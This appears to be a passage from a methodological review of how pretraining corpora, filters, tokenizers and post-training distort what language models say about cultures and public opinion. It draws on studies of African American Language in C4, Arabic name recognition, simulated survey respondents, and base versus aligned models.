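When members of a culture don't describe their own lives, the descriptions of them in a corpus may come from journalists, tourists and advertisers. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in texts in African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. They searched 12 open training corpora for such texts with a classifier, then asked three native speakers trained in linguistics to judge 1,054 of those it found in C4, a cleaned-up corpus made from Common Crawl.

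Of the texts in the standard version of C4 that had recognisable features of the variety, the judges thought 51% were unlikely to be by native speakers. They thought most of these were machine-generated. Others came from company accounts using the style to sell something, or from forum users who exaggerated it. About 12% of the documents the classifier picked out of C4 shared runs of words with hip-hop lyrics, which are part of Black culture but a poor guide to how people talk at home.

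The classifier made many errors. Even among the texts it scored highest, the judges found features of the variety in only 23%, and many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names. So the shares that Deas and colleagues report, from 0.0009% to 0.18% of documents, are probably too high. Outsiders or machines also seem to have produced half of the matches that looked genuine, which a researcher who only counted matches would have missed.

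### What filters remove

Developers discard most of what a web crawl contains, and they discard more of some groups' writing than others'. C4's developers dropped every page that contained a word from a list of offensive terms. Deas and colleagues' counts for C4 with and without this filter imply that it removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those a classifier labelled African American Language.

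Newer filters use a trained model to score pages. Deas and colleagues tested 16 filters for language, toxicity or quality on equal numbers of web texts in African American Language and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language.

It's hard to tell from a filter's description whom it will disadvantage. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filters trained on Wikipedia and a similar collection give high scores to text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Yet two of the three exceptions in Deas and colleagues' test were filters that used Wikipedia as an example of good writing. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that most toxic sentences survived quality filtering, so a quality filter can't replace a safety filter. Each filter needs to be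 tested on samples of the relevant group's writing. This is difficult for groups that rarely appear in text. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) searched 102,727 English web documents for mentions of 17 world regions to compare how filters treat them, but seven regions appeared in too few sentences to analyse.

In the worked example, suppose a filter keeps 90% of the agreeing pages and 45% of the opposing ones, perhaps because opponents swear more. The 60 units of agreeing text shrink to 54, and the 120 units of opposing text also shrink to 54. The filtered text is split 50:50. In terms of odds, meaning the amount that agrees divided by the amount that disagrees:

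odds in the corpus = odds in the population × ratio of writing rates × ratio of shares kept

1 = 1.5 × (1/3) × 2

The second error partly cancels the first, so the finished corpus is only 10 points off, compared with 27 points before filtering. If supporters had instead written three times as much, the same filter would give odds of 1.5 × 3 × 2 = 9, and 90% of the text would agree.

A researcher who knew both ratios could also use the formula in reverse, dividing them out to recover the 60%. But measuring how much supporters and opponents write requires a survey that asks people for their opinions and links their answers to what they publish, and the researcher would already have the 60% from those answers.

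### Copies and machine-written pages

When 200 local newspapers carry the same column, one person's opinion appears on 200 web pages. Developers usually remove many such copies, but some then add repetition back, as the Olmo 3 team did with its highest-scoring pages. Carlini and colleagues found in 2023 that models memorise more of a text when it is repeated more often. The apparent balance of opinion can therefore depend on whether a researcher counts pages, distinct pages or tokens seen in training.

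More and more web pages contain text that a language model wrote or edited, so they have no human author in the usual sense. Visokay and colleagues ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages sampled from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. They corrected for the detectors' errors, using crawls from before ChatGPT to estimate how often the detectors flag human writing and labelled texts to estimate how often they miss machine writing. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that a model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English.

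Machine text was most common on the sites that few others link to, where it appeared on 27.5% of pages, against 11.6% on the best-connected sites. These sites belong to hairdressers, local clubs and private individuals, and are where a student of culture would hope to find writing by ordinary people. However, a page with one AI-edited passage counts as much in these figures as a page that a model wrote entirely.

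Some developers also add machine-generated text to the corpus on purpose. Wilson and colleagues note that about 40% of the pretraining text for Microsoft's Phi-4 was synthetic. Such a model learns about a population partly from text that earlier models generated about it.

### Tracing answers to documents

When a model's training corpus is open, researchers can check whether its training text supports what it says about a culture. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) did this in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, using a method they call MEMOED. They studied OLMo-7B, an early model from the Allen Institute, and its open corpus, Dolma. The model completed sentences about what a neighbour of a given nationality probably eats for dinner or is probably wearing, 300 times per topic for each of 110 cultures. Another model then extracted the foods and garments from the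 completions.

For each pair of an item and a culture, such as miso soup and Japan, the method works in three steps.

1. It finds the documents that mention both and keeps the relevant ones. A document counts if it mentions Japan at least as often as all other cultures together and both terms fit into one stretch of training text (2,048 tokens). If Japan gets between half as many mentions as the others and an equal number, the document counts only if the two terms are within two sentences of each other.
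2. It divides the number of relevant documents by the number of all documents that mention miso soup. The result is Japan's contribution score.
3. It compares Japan's score with the scores of the other cultures for which the model also produced miso soup. If Japan's is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average, the association counts as memorised. For items that the model gave to five cultures or fewer, the culture with the highest score qualifies if it passes a minimum.

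By this test, 97 of the 110 cultures had at least one memorised food, but only 45 had a memorised garment. Cultures that appeared in more documents had more memorised items (rank correlation 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing). For rarely mentioned cultures, the model gave generic items such as chicken or jeans, or items it associated with a better-known culture, such as kimonos for South Koreans. Generic items made up 79% of all responses about food and 91% of those about clothing. Memorised foods made up 42% of the responses for Mexico and none of those for Trinidad.

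Li and colleagues call the generic answers undesirable because they aren't informative, but that depends on the claim the answers are used to support. A person in Tokyo on an ordinary day is much more likely to be wearing a shirt than a kimono, so "shirt" may be the better answer about what people wear. But because the model gives that answer for nearly everyone, it isn't evidence that the model has learned anything about Japan.

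The test can also misjudge items that cultures share. It assigns biryani to India and the hijab to Iran, and treats biryani in answers about Pakistan and the hijab in answers about Saudi Arabia as borrowed, though Pakistanis eat biryani and many Saudi women wear the hijab. The threshold also fails when the model gave an item to six or seven cultures. None of six or seven numbers can be 2.6 standard deviations above their average, so the item can't count as memorised for any of those cultures. MEMOED is best at identifying items that text associates distinctively with one culture. When Li and colleagues asked people born in eight of the countries which items were typical of their culture, the answers agreed well with MEMOED's for clothing (an F1 score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect) and less well for food (0.67).

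### Culture in the later training data

*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) examined data from pretraining and from the later stages of training. A language model tagged 5.6 million samples from ten datasets by subject, task, language and the place they concern. It also tagged whether each sample had cultural content, which could be a fact, a preference, a social norm, a prejudice or a general reference such as a holiday. The main comparison uses one popular dataset from each stage.

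| Stage | Dataset | Samples with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | CulturaX | 65.0% |
| Instruction tuning | Dolci Instruct | 12.1% |
| Alignment | UltraFeedback | 17.9% |
| Reasoning | OpenThoughts | 0.8% |

Sahu and colleagues describe a consistent decline, although the share is higher in the alignment data than in the instruction data. Part of the drop comes from subject matter, since mathematics makes up 42% of the Dolci samples and 89% of the OpenThoughts samples. But the share also falls within subjects. In the humanities and arts, it falls from 88% of samples in CulturaX to 49% in Dolci.

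The design exaggerates the contrast between training stages because the team tagged whole documents for pretraining but only prompts for the later stages, and a long document has more room for a cultural reference than a short request. The CulturaX sample also contains 100,000 English documents and 10,000 from each other language, so the 65% describes an evened-out mix of languages that no developer trains on. Human annotators agreed only weakly on what counts as cultural, with scores from 0.24 to 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The fall from 65% to 0.8% remains despite these problems, but the exact size of each step means little. Data used after pretraining can also have a high share. The Aya Dataset, which consists of instruction data written by a multilingual community of volunteers, reached 68%.

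The location tags are more reliable, and they show which places the cultural samples in each language are about. In CulturaX, 32% of the Spanish cultural samples with a location concern Spain and 13% concern Mexico, which has more than twice Spain's population. A researcher who prompts in Spanish to learn about "Spanish speakers" may get a disproportionately European answer. Adding languages to a dataset brought in more places, but after a point it no longer raised the overall share of cultural content.

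All these figures describe what is in the data. As Sahu and colleagues say, nobody yet knows how much the later stages of training overwrite the cultural knowledge from pretraining.

### From corpus audits to experiments

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) drew random samples of documents from the training data of three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and used language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The pretraining corpora contained 1.66 to 2.55 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, and the ratios were higher in the post-training data. The classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

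They then compared texts and models on eight policy issues. A corpus's stance on an issue was the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided by their sum. To measure the models' stances, they collected 2,160 answers to each of 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, varying the wording and the instructions. The correlation between the two sets of stances averaged 0.88, although for Pythia it was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

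Most of those correlations are high, but each is based on only eight issues and doesn't measure the size of the lean. A model that doubled its corpus's lean on every issue would still correlate perfectly with the corpus. The audit also compares models only with text, so it can't show whether the public leans the same way. And as Ceron and colleagues point out, the result doesn't establish that changing the data would change the model.

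To establish whether a body of text influences a model's answers, researchers have to train one model with the text and another without it, an experiment usually called an ablation. In the worked example, they would test the influence of opponents' forums by replacing the forum pages with neutral text of the same length, so that both models get the same amount of training. They would repeat each run with several random seeds. If agreement was 50% with the forums and 58% without them, and the results varied little between seeds, the forums lowered agreement by about 8 percentage points. Neuman and Coleman's religious variants of Llama came close to this design, but the amount of added text differed between traditions.

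Training large models repeatedly is expensive, so *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes testing changes to the training data on very small models. These models are usually trained on simple text, at about a fifth-grade reading level, compared with eighth grade for the text used to train BERT, an older and larger model. A small model may show whether a body of text has any effect, but it is a weak guide to how big the effect would be in a large model.

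### What a researcher can check, and what stays hidden

A researcher who can choose the model should use one with an open corpus and begin by counting how often the group under study appears in it. Li and colleagues counted mentions in Dolma with a public search index. *Infini-News* (2026) offers a similar index of 1.36 billion news articles since 2016, and Hugging Face (2026) hosts a copy of Common Crawl's page index that anyone can use to count the pages in each language in a few minutes for a few cents. A news archive or a raw crawl can show that a group hardly appears in the material developers draw on, although it isn't the corpus of any particular model.

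Counts of a group's name can mislead, because some names are ambiguous ("Georgia" is a country and an American state) and many passages that name a group come from outsiders. It helps to read a random sample of the matches and note who seems to be speaking. For small languages, even the language labels are uncertain. Infini-News has two language detectors, which give different article counts for some African and Indo-Aryan languages.

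Anyone who publishes a claim based on a model should report the corpus and its version, the dates of the crawls, the share of each language, and the filters. The dates matter more now because a crawl from 2021 contains almost no machine-written text, while one from August 2026 contains a good deal. If the developer has published only a cut-off date, the researcher should say so, because a cut-off gives the age of the newest text, not of most of it.

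For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can do these checks. Access to a model's weights isn't enough. Anyone can download Llama 3, but Deas and colleagues couldn't include its corpus in their audit because Meta hasn't released it. Outsiders can sometimes show that a closed model was trained on a particular text, as *Speak, Memory* did for novels, but they can't learn what share of the corpus that text made up, how often it recurred, or which pages a filter removed.

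Researchers can make an informed guess about a closed corpus from the open ones. Ceron and colleagues found that the political stances of four pretraining datasets correlated at 0.96 on average, despite different sources and filters, so a closed corpus of English web text probably leans the same way. A guess about a people with only a few thousand pages in the crawl is much less reliable, because one company's language detector or block list could have removed most of those pages.

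## What tokenization, shared parameters and training add of their own

Even if a researcher knew what share of the passages in a corpus agree with a statement about marriage, the model's answers could still differ from that share, because learning the text introduces errors of its own. In theory, the training objective should introduce none.

### What a perfect learner would do

The cross-entropy loss, as the first section explained, is lowest when the model's probabilities, Q, match the corpus's own frequencies, P. At any one point in the text, the average loss splits into two parts:

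L = −Σ P(w) log Q(w) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q)

The entropy H(P) measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no model can reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise.

If "agree" follows 60% of the time and "disagree" 40%, a model that gives "agree" the probability q has a loss of −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q). This is lowest where 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.6. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.673 at q = 0.6, 0.984 at q = 0.9, and infinite at q = 1. Pretraining therefore penalizes exaggerating a majority, so when a model gives the same answer every time, something else must be the cause.

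The guarantee holds only for contexts that occur in the corpus. A prompt that describes a 46-year-old Catholic electrician from Ohio and then asks a survey question has probably never appeared before, so the answer depends on how the network extends patterns from other text. If the prompt doesn't indicate a decade or a country, even a perfect prediction is an average over decades and countries, weighted by how much text comes from each.

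### Why real models depart from it

A real network has a limited number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and it uses the same ones for every language, period and subject. This sharing lets a model that has read about mortgages in English discuss them in Portuguese. But it can also blur differences between groups, and the resulting errors barely raise the loss when one group is small.

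Suppose 70% of English passages on some question agree, while in a smaller language only 30% do, and the smaller language supplies 1% of the text. A network that learns a separate probability for each language has an average loss of 0.611. If it uses one probability for both, the best value is 69.6% and the loss is 0.614. That value is off by 0.4 points for English and 39.6 points for the smaller language, yet the loss is only about half of one per cent higher. The same applies to a decade that left little text.

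Real networks can usually tell languages apart, so they don't merge them this crudely, but they still share a great deal between languages. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) cite studies of models' internal workings which found that the same concept in different languages activates largely the same neurons, and that models work in a shared, English-centred space before producing words in the prompt's language.

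Tokenization adds a different kind of error. Before training, developers usually build the vocabulary with an algorithm that starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often. Common words become one token, while rare words stay split into several. A language with little text in the mix usually gets more tokens per word, so the model has to combine several tokens for a word it would handle as a single token in English. Splitting words can also distort measurements. If the word for "agree" takes three tokens, its probability is the product of three probabilities, and a researcher who reads only the first token's probability also counts every other word that begins with that token.

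### Arabic names that are also ordinary words

Models working in Arabic often favour Western names and foods. Naous and Xu (2025) investigated why in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*. They collected 58,086 names of people, places, dishes, drinks, authors, sports clubs and religious buildings, labelled them Arab or Western, and matched the Arabic and English versions. They also translated 367 passages from Arabic posts on X into English to run the same tests in both languages. In one test, a model had to pick the name out of a passage. These are some of the accuracy figures for Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, in per cent.

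| Type of name | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Women's names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Dishes | 84.1 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Drinks | 82.7 | 78.2 | 99.1 | 97.7 |

The gap for places was 14.9 points in Arabic and 1.3 in English. For drinks, however, the model did better in Arabic on Arab items than on Western ones. A second test compared the probabilities that models gave to Arab and Western names in a blank that only an Arab name would suit. In nearly all cases, the models again favoured Western names more in Arabic than in English, although they did badly on food and drink in both languages. A researcher who prompts in Arabic to get more Arab answers may therefore get more Western ones.

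The usual explanation, that models see too few Arab names, accounts for only part of the problem. Naous and Xu counted how often each name appears in mC4, a public multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, because the developers of these models haven't released their training data. Models struggled with names that appeared fewer than ten times, especially the names of people and dishes in Arabic. Accuracy was highest for names with roughly 1,000 to 100,000 appearances and dropped again above a million, far more steeply in Arabic than in English.

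Many of these frequent names are also ordinary Arabic words. "Makloube", for example, is a rice dish, but the word also means "flipped". Arabic has no capital letters to separate the two uses, as English does with "Mark" and "mark". Naous and Xu took the 100 most frequent place names in each Arab country and used a dictionary to find the ones with other meanings. Models with around 70 billion parameters barely reached 70% accuracy on those names, while most models got near 90% on place names with no other meaning. In countries where many place names double as words, Llama's accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The difficulty largely disappeared when they tested the same places in English.

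Other languages written in Arabic script cause similar problems. For example, the name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane looks like the Farsi word for "weight". Accuracy on Arab places and dishes fell as the strings that spell their names became more common in Farsi, Urdu, Kurdish, Tajik and Pashto text.

This changes what the frequency result means, because a string that appears a million times in the corpus may refer to the dish in only a small fraction of those occurrences. The dish itself could therefore be rare in the corpus. Counts like MEMOED's can mislead for the same reason.

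Models did worst on names that were a single token and better on names the tokenizer had split into several. This runs against the common complaint that tokenizers split non-English words too much. Naous and Xu suggest that a one-token name enters the network in the same form as the ordinary word with the same spelling, and that larger Arabic vocabularies make this worse by merging more frequent words into single tokens. The problem was clearest in ARBERT, a model trained only on Arabic with a vocabulary of 93,000 tokens, so sharing parameters with other languages can't be the whole cause.

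The evidence for double meanings is stronger than the evidence for tokenization. Tokenizers merge frequent words into single tokens, and frequent words are also often ambiguous, so the effects of frequency, merging and ambiguity are hard to separate. Naous and Xu compared existing models, which differ in training data as well as in vocabulary size. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, someone would have to train the same model twice on the same text with different vocabularies.

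These tests measure whether a model recognises a name, not its opinions, but a failure to recognise a name can be mistaken for a preference. A model that interprets "makloube" as "flipped" will seldom name the dish when asked about lunch, and a researcher could record this as a preference for another dish, such as lasagne.

### Language as a stand-in for culture

Researchers often translate a questionnaire and treat a model's answers in each language as the views of that language's speakers. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) examined what else changes with the language. They wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, modelled on real chatbot conversations, and left out any mention of a culture. Five open models answered each request ten times in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese.

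They then translated all the answers into English and had another model assign each one to English or Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish culture. For most answers, it chose a culture that matched the language of the original prompt. So the models had supplied a cultural setting that nobody had asked for. However, the classifying model had no category for answers with no particular culture, and a single mention of rupees could be enough to reveal an answer's culture. The test shows that answers carry traces of a culture, but not that the advice reflects what people in that culture would recommend.

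Jain and Chopra also gave one of the models, Qwen3-14B, more than 750 factual questions about customs in 29 regions, translated into the same languages. Its accuracy on a given country depended significantly on the language of the question. Adding random strings of characters to the questions lowered accuracy, but swapping one string for another made no significant difference (p = 0.80). The language effect is therefore more than the variation that any change of prompt produces.

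In the advice test, answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were also consistently worse. If a model's Hindi and English answers to a survey differ, part of the difference may come from the model's lower competence in Hindi, and a researcher who compares only the answers can't tell how much.

Hu, Peng and colleagues varied both the model and the language. They gave GPT-4o, from the American company OpenAI, and ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, eight tasks on which psychologists have found differences between East Asians and North Americans. For drawing tasks, they used each company's image generator. They ran each task 100 times for each combination of model and language, at a temperature of 1.

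In one task, the models chose the two items that belong together from sets such as seagull, sky and dog. East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, because seagulls are found there, while Americans more often pair it with the dog, because both are animals. Higher scores mean more pairings like seagull and sky. The GPT-4o figures below are derived from the team's reported averages.

| Model | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
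|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.30 | 8.90 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 6.78 | 5.30 |

GPT-4o, the American model, gave more "East Asian" answers than ERNIE, the Chinese one, in both languages. Averaged over the two models, the prompt language made almost no difference (7.04 against 7.10), and Hu and colleagues conclude that it failed to trigger the expected way of thinking. But Chinese prompts moved GPT-4o by 1.6 points in the direction that human studies predict and ERNIE by about 1.5 points in the opposite direction, so the two effects nearly cancelled out in the average.

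Other tasks were just as inconsistent. The image generators drew more objects in a landscape when prompted in Chinese, as East Asians tend to, but the models mentioned more when describing a scene in English. When explaining why an employee kept arriving late, ERNIE put more weight on the individual in English than in Chinese, while GPT-4o's ratings of individual causes barely changed. English prompts also raised both models' average ratings of how often they would like to feel excited and how often they would like to feel calm. Wanting to feel excited is more typical of Americans and wanting to feel calm is more typical of Chinese people, so a switch to an American outlook can't explain both increases.

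A study from MIT Sloan, published in Nature Human Behaviour, did find the expected pattern. According to PsyPost, Chinese prompts gave answers more focused on relationships and context, and English prompts gave more individualistic ones. Two such studies could reach different results because the effect of language can reverse from one model to the next, as it did in the seagull task.

Hu and colleagues tested only one model family from each country, so they can't attribute any of these differences to Chinese or American origin. Their human benchmarks also come from earlier experiments. Still, their results show that changing the language doesn't reliably move a model's answers towards those of the language's speakers, and Jain and Chopra's show that translation can't be treated as neutral. A researcher who wants to know about Kenya should name Kenya in the prompt and ask in both Swahili and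 English. Because the country stays the same, differences between the two sets of answers show how much the language contributes.

### Machine bias

Even in a single language, a model's errors may not correspond to anyone's point of view. In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, Boelaert and colleagues (2025) had models answer survey questionnaires with respondents' social characteristics in the prompt, then compared their answers with those of real people. They were responding to a debate between those who think a well-prompted model can represent a wide range of people and those who think models have a social bias, meaning that their answers reflect the views of particular groups, such as the Californian technology elite.

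In *Machine Bias*, Boelaert and colleagues reject both positions. They found that the models' answers on each topic were strongly biased and varied much less than people's, and that the direction of the bias changed at random from one topic to the next. They named this pattern machine bias.

The 2024 preprint's argument depends on a strict definition of social bias, according to passages reproduced in the French reading note *Les LLM ont-ils leur propre vision du monde ?* (2024). A researcher has to show that the model consistently favours the position of one person or group, not just that its answers are inaccurate. The models didn't show this consistency. Changing the social characteristics in the prompt moved their answers only slightly, and not in the way that real answers differ, so the small variance was the main source of the pattern of errors.

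Low variance in a model's answers can look like a social bias. Suppose a model agrees with every statement, whatever persona it has. If 70% of graduates and 50% of other people agree with one statement, the model is 30 points away from graduates and 50 from everyone else, so it appears to represent graduates. If 40% of graduates and 65% of others agree with the next, the distances are 60 and 35 points, and it appears to represent people without degrees. Some group will always be nearest to a fixed answer, so a researcher who tested only the first statement would mistakenly report a bias towards graduates.

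Later, separate work supports the same conclusion. Motoki and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT's political leanings vary in degree and direction with the theme. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reanalysed scores that 2,286 respondents to the 2016 American National Election Studies gave to political parties, alongside scores from GPT-4 and Falcon-40B under matching personas. The models' error changed direction between subgroups. Within subgroups, the slopes relating simulated to real scores ranged from −0.004 to 0.274, where good calibration would give 1. A researcher therefore can't measure a model's error on one topic or group and subtract it from the results for another.

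### Whether unrepresentative text could explain it

If the same over-represented people wrote most of the text on every subject, a model's errors should always lean towards their views. Boelaert and colleagues' result counts against that simple version of the text explanation. It is weaker evidence against a version in which the over-represented writers change with the subject. For example, opponents of a new road may write most of the text about the road, and enthusiasts most of the text about cycling. The errors would then change direction from topic to topic and look random to anyone who hadn't examined the text.

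Ceron and colleagues' audit gives this version some support, since the models' stances on eight policy issues closely followed those in their training data. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) describes a comparison across countries that also gives it some support. That comparison linked 44% of GPT-4o's ability to reflect a society's values to the digital resources available in the society's main language. Errors were five times as high in languages with few resources as in those with many.

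A moderate social bias could also escape notice. Suppose a model came closer to graduates than to other people on 14 of 20 topics. If each group were equally likely to be nearer on each topic, graduates would be nearer on 14 or more about 6% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so a researcher would attribute the result to chance.

Unrepresentative text explains the low variance much less well. If the network has learned the text well and the software samples at a temperature of 1, the answers would be nearly unanimous only if the text were too.

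A habit of favouring one end of the answer scale, whatever the item, is another possible cause. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) separated this habit from the trait that a personality questionnaire is meant to measure. The habit accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models, compared with 9–16% of those between people. Among 46 open models, it was only slightly weaker in larger ones. A model that tended to agree with any statement would look progressive on a survey made up of progressive statements, and conservative if the survey were reworded to use conservative ones.

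With an open model, researchers could measure the balance of opinion in the training corpus on each survey topic, ask each question in a normal and a reversed wording, and check directly whether the model's errors vary with that balance or with the wording. If they varied with neither, the case that the model itself adds a bias would be much stronger.

### Architecture or post-training

The 2024 preprint attributed machine bias to the nature of current language models as well as their training data. The abstract of the published article describes the pattern but gives no cause. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues more generally that harmful biases are inevitable with the current design of such models. But "the nature of the model" could mean the network's architecture, the prediction objective, post-training or how the software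 picks words, and these have different remedies.

The pretraining objective is unlikely to cause low variance, since it penalises overconfident predictions. Greedy decoding could explain some cases, but not all. When Hu and colleagues asked ERNIE in English how often it would like to feel calm, all 100 runs gave the maximum rating, even at a sampling temperature of 1. They attribute this to post-training, which rewards a cheerful and helpful manner. This is plausible, but they can't confirm it because they didn't test a base model.

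Low variance isn't unique to language models either. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, predicted Europeans' attitudes to AI from their social characteristics, using four language models and four conventional statistical methods trained on real answers. The conventional predictions got the averages nearly right but varied much less than people's answers did, because such methods predict a typical answer for each kind of person and leave out the disagreement within each group. Some of the language models came closer to the real spread on some outcomes, but a wider spread could come with large errors in the average, so correcting the variance doesn't remove the bias.

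*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) concludes that such studies show how far simulated answers diverge from human ones but reveal little about why. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to train differently designed networks on the same text. The effect of post-training is easier to isolate, because when a developer releases a model's versions from before and after post-training, anyone can ask both the same questions. Lyman and colleagues (2025) have already shown that alignment can materially change how faithfully a model simulates groups of people, so it makes sense to start with this comparison.

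## Choosing between a base model and an aligned one

Asking a base model and its aligned version the same questions shows how post-training changed the answers, but not which version a researcher should use. Base models stay closer to the balance of opinion in their training text, aligned models follow instructions better, and either can come closer to what people actually say.

### How post-training changes the probabilities

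Developers usually begin alignment with supervised fine-tuning. They pair each prompt with a good answer and train the model to predict it, using the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining. The result differs from pretraining because a prompt usually comes with only one answer, so the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer explain in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026). If 60 answers to the same prompt agreed with a statement and 40 disagreed, the same loss would teach the model a 60–40 split.

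Reward-based training usually follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kinds of answers people prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. For mathematics and code, developers can also reward answers that pass an automatic check.

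Training for reward alone could push a model a long way from ordinary language, so developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL(P_new ‖ P_base)

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section, which here measures how far the new probabilities are from the base model's. The number β sets the strength of the reward relative to the penalty. A larger β means a weaker penalty and more pressure towards high-reward answers. The best possible solution is

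P_new(answer) = P_base(answer) × exp(β × reward) / sum over all answers of P_base × exp(β × reward)

In other words, training multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(β × reward) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When there are only two answers, the formula is simpler in odds:

odds after = odds before × exp(β × reward gap)

In the worked example, the filtered text was split 50:50 between agreement and disagreement. Suppose the base model learned that split perfectly, the reward for agreeing is 1 higher than the reward for disagreeing, and β is 2. The odds of agreement rise from 1 to exp(2) = 7.39, so the aligned model agrees 7.39/8.39 = 88% of the time.

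A reward gap of 1 is moderate. Under the statistical model that developers usually fit to raters' comparisons, it means that raters pick the agreeing answer about 73% of the time. With β at 1, the model would also agree 73% of the time. Its agreement rises to 88% with β at 2 and 99% with β at 5, so a model can become more one-sided than both its training text and its raters. Even a 55–45 majority among raters produces 88% agreement if β is 10.

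If both answers earn the same reward, exp(0) = 1 and the odds don't change. In theory, then, post-training shifts an opinion only if the rewards favour one side. Real training only approximates this solution, and training on one prompt also changes the model's answers to others.

### Why the output can't identify the population

The 88% came from a population in which 60% agree. If only a third of people in a second population agree, and everyone writes the same amount, then 30 of every 90 units of text come from people who agree and 60 from people who disagree. The same filter keeps 90% of the agreeing text and 45% of the opposing text, which leaves 27 units of each.

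| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| People who agree | 60% | 33% |
| Text that agrees, as written | 33% | 33% |
| Text that agrees, after filtering | 50% | 50% |
| Answers that agree, after post-training | 88% | 88% |

Most people agree in one population and most disagree in the other, but the two models are identical. The whole chain fits in one line:

odds in the output = odds in the population × ratio of writing rates × ratio of shares kept × exp(β × reward gap)

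For the first population this is 1.5 × (1/3) × 2 × 7.39, and for the second it is 0.5 × 1 × 2 × 7.39. Both equal 7.39, as does the result for a population in which 88% of people agree and nothing distorts the text or the model. A researcher who sees only the output has one equation with four unknowns. Asking the model a million more times would make her estimate of the 88% more precise, but it wouldn't help her find the four unknowns.

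With access to the base model, researchers can measure how much post-training changed the answers. If the base model agrees with a statement 50% of the time and the aligned model 88%, post-training multiplied the odds of agreement by about 7. If the training corpus is open and includes records of what was filtered out, researchers can also compare the share of agreeing texts that the filter kept with the share of disagreeing texts. They still need data about people to measure how often those who hold each view write about it.

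Post-training can also hide differences between groups. Suppose text from one country expresses agreement 60% of the time and text from another 40%. With the same reward gap and β, the aligned model's figures are 92% and 83%, so a difference of 20 points shrinks to 9. The odds ratio stays at 2.25, which makes it a better basis for comparison than the percentages, but only if the reward gap is the same for both countries. If raters accepted a harsh opinion from one nationality but saw it as a stereotype from another, the odds ratio would change too.

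### Approved behaviour and actual behaviour

Raters reward answers they approve of, but people often behave in ways that raters wouldn't approve of. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested whether this makes aligned models worse at predicting behaviour. They used 120 pairs of open models, each a base model and an aligned version from the same developer, and 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games. The players divided a sum of money, decided whether to believe a seller, haggled over a price, or repeatedly played the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Battle of the Sexes.

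For each decision, the team gave a model the rules and the history of the game and read the probabilities it assigned to the possible moves, such as "accept" and "reject". The better model in a pair was the one whose probabilities correlated more strongly with what people did. They left out a pair if either model put less than 80% of its probability on valid moves, or if both had correlations below 0.3. They then repeated the comparison on games that people played only once and on choices between two lotteries.

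| Decisions | Pairs where the base model did better | Pairs where the aligned model did better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Across the repeated games, base models did better in 213 comparisons and aligned models in 22. Aligned models did better in the one-shot games, the lotteries and the first round of the longer games. In bargaining, for example, they did better in 61 of 93 pairs in round one but in only 4 of 86 from round two onwards.

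Shapira and colleagues explain the reversal by how closely people follow normative theory, which describes how people should act. In one-shot games, people's choices correlated fairly well (0.62) with the Nash equilibrium, game theory's standard solution, and aligned models' predictions were closer to that equilibrium than base models' were. After a few rounds, people reward kindness, retaliate and respond to what their particular opponent has done. Base models still won about five to one when both models got the same plain text, so prompt format doesn't explain the result. Telling the models to act selfishly or emotionally didn't close the gap either.

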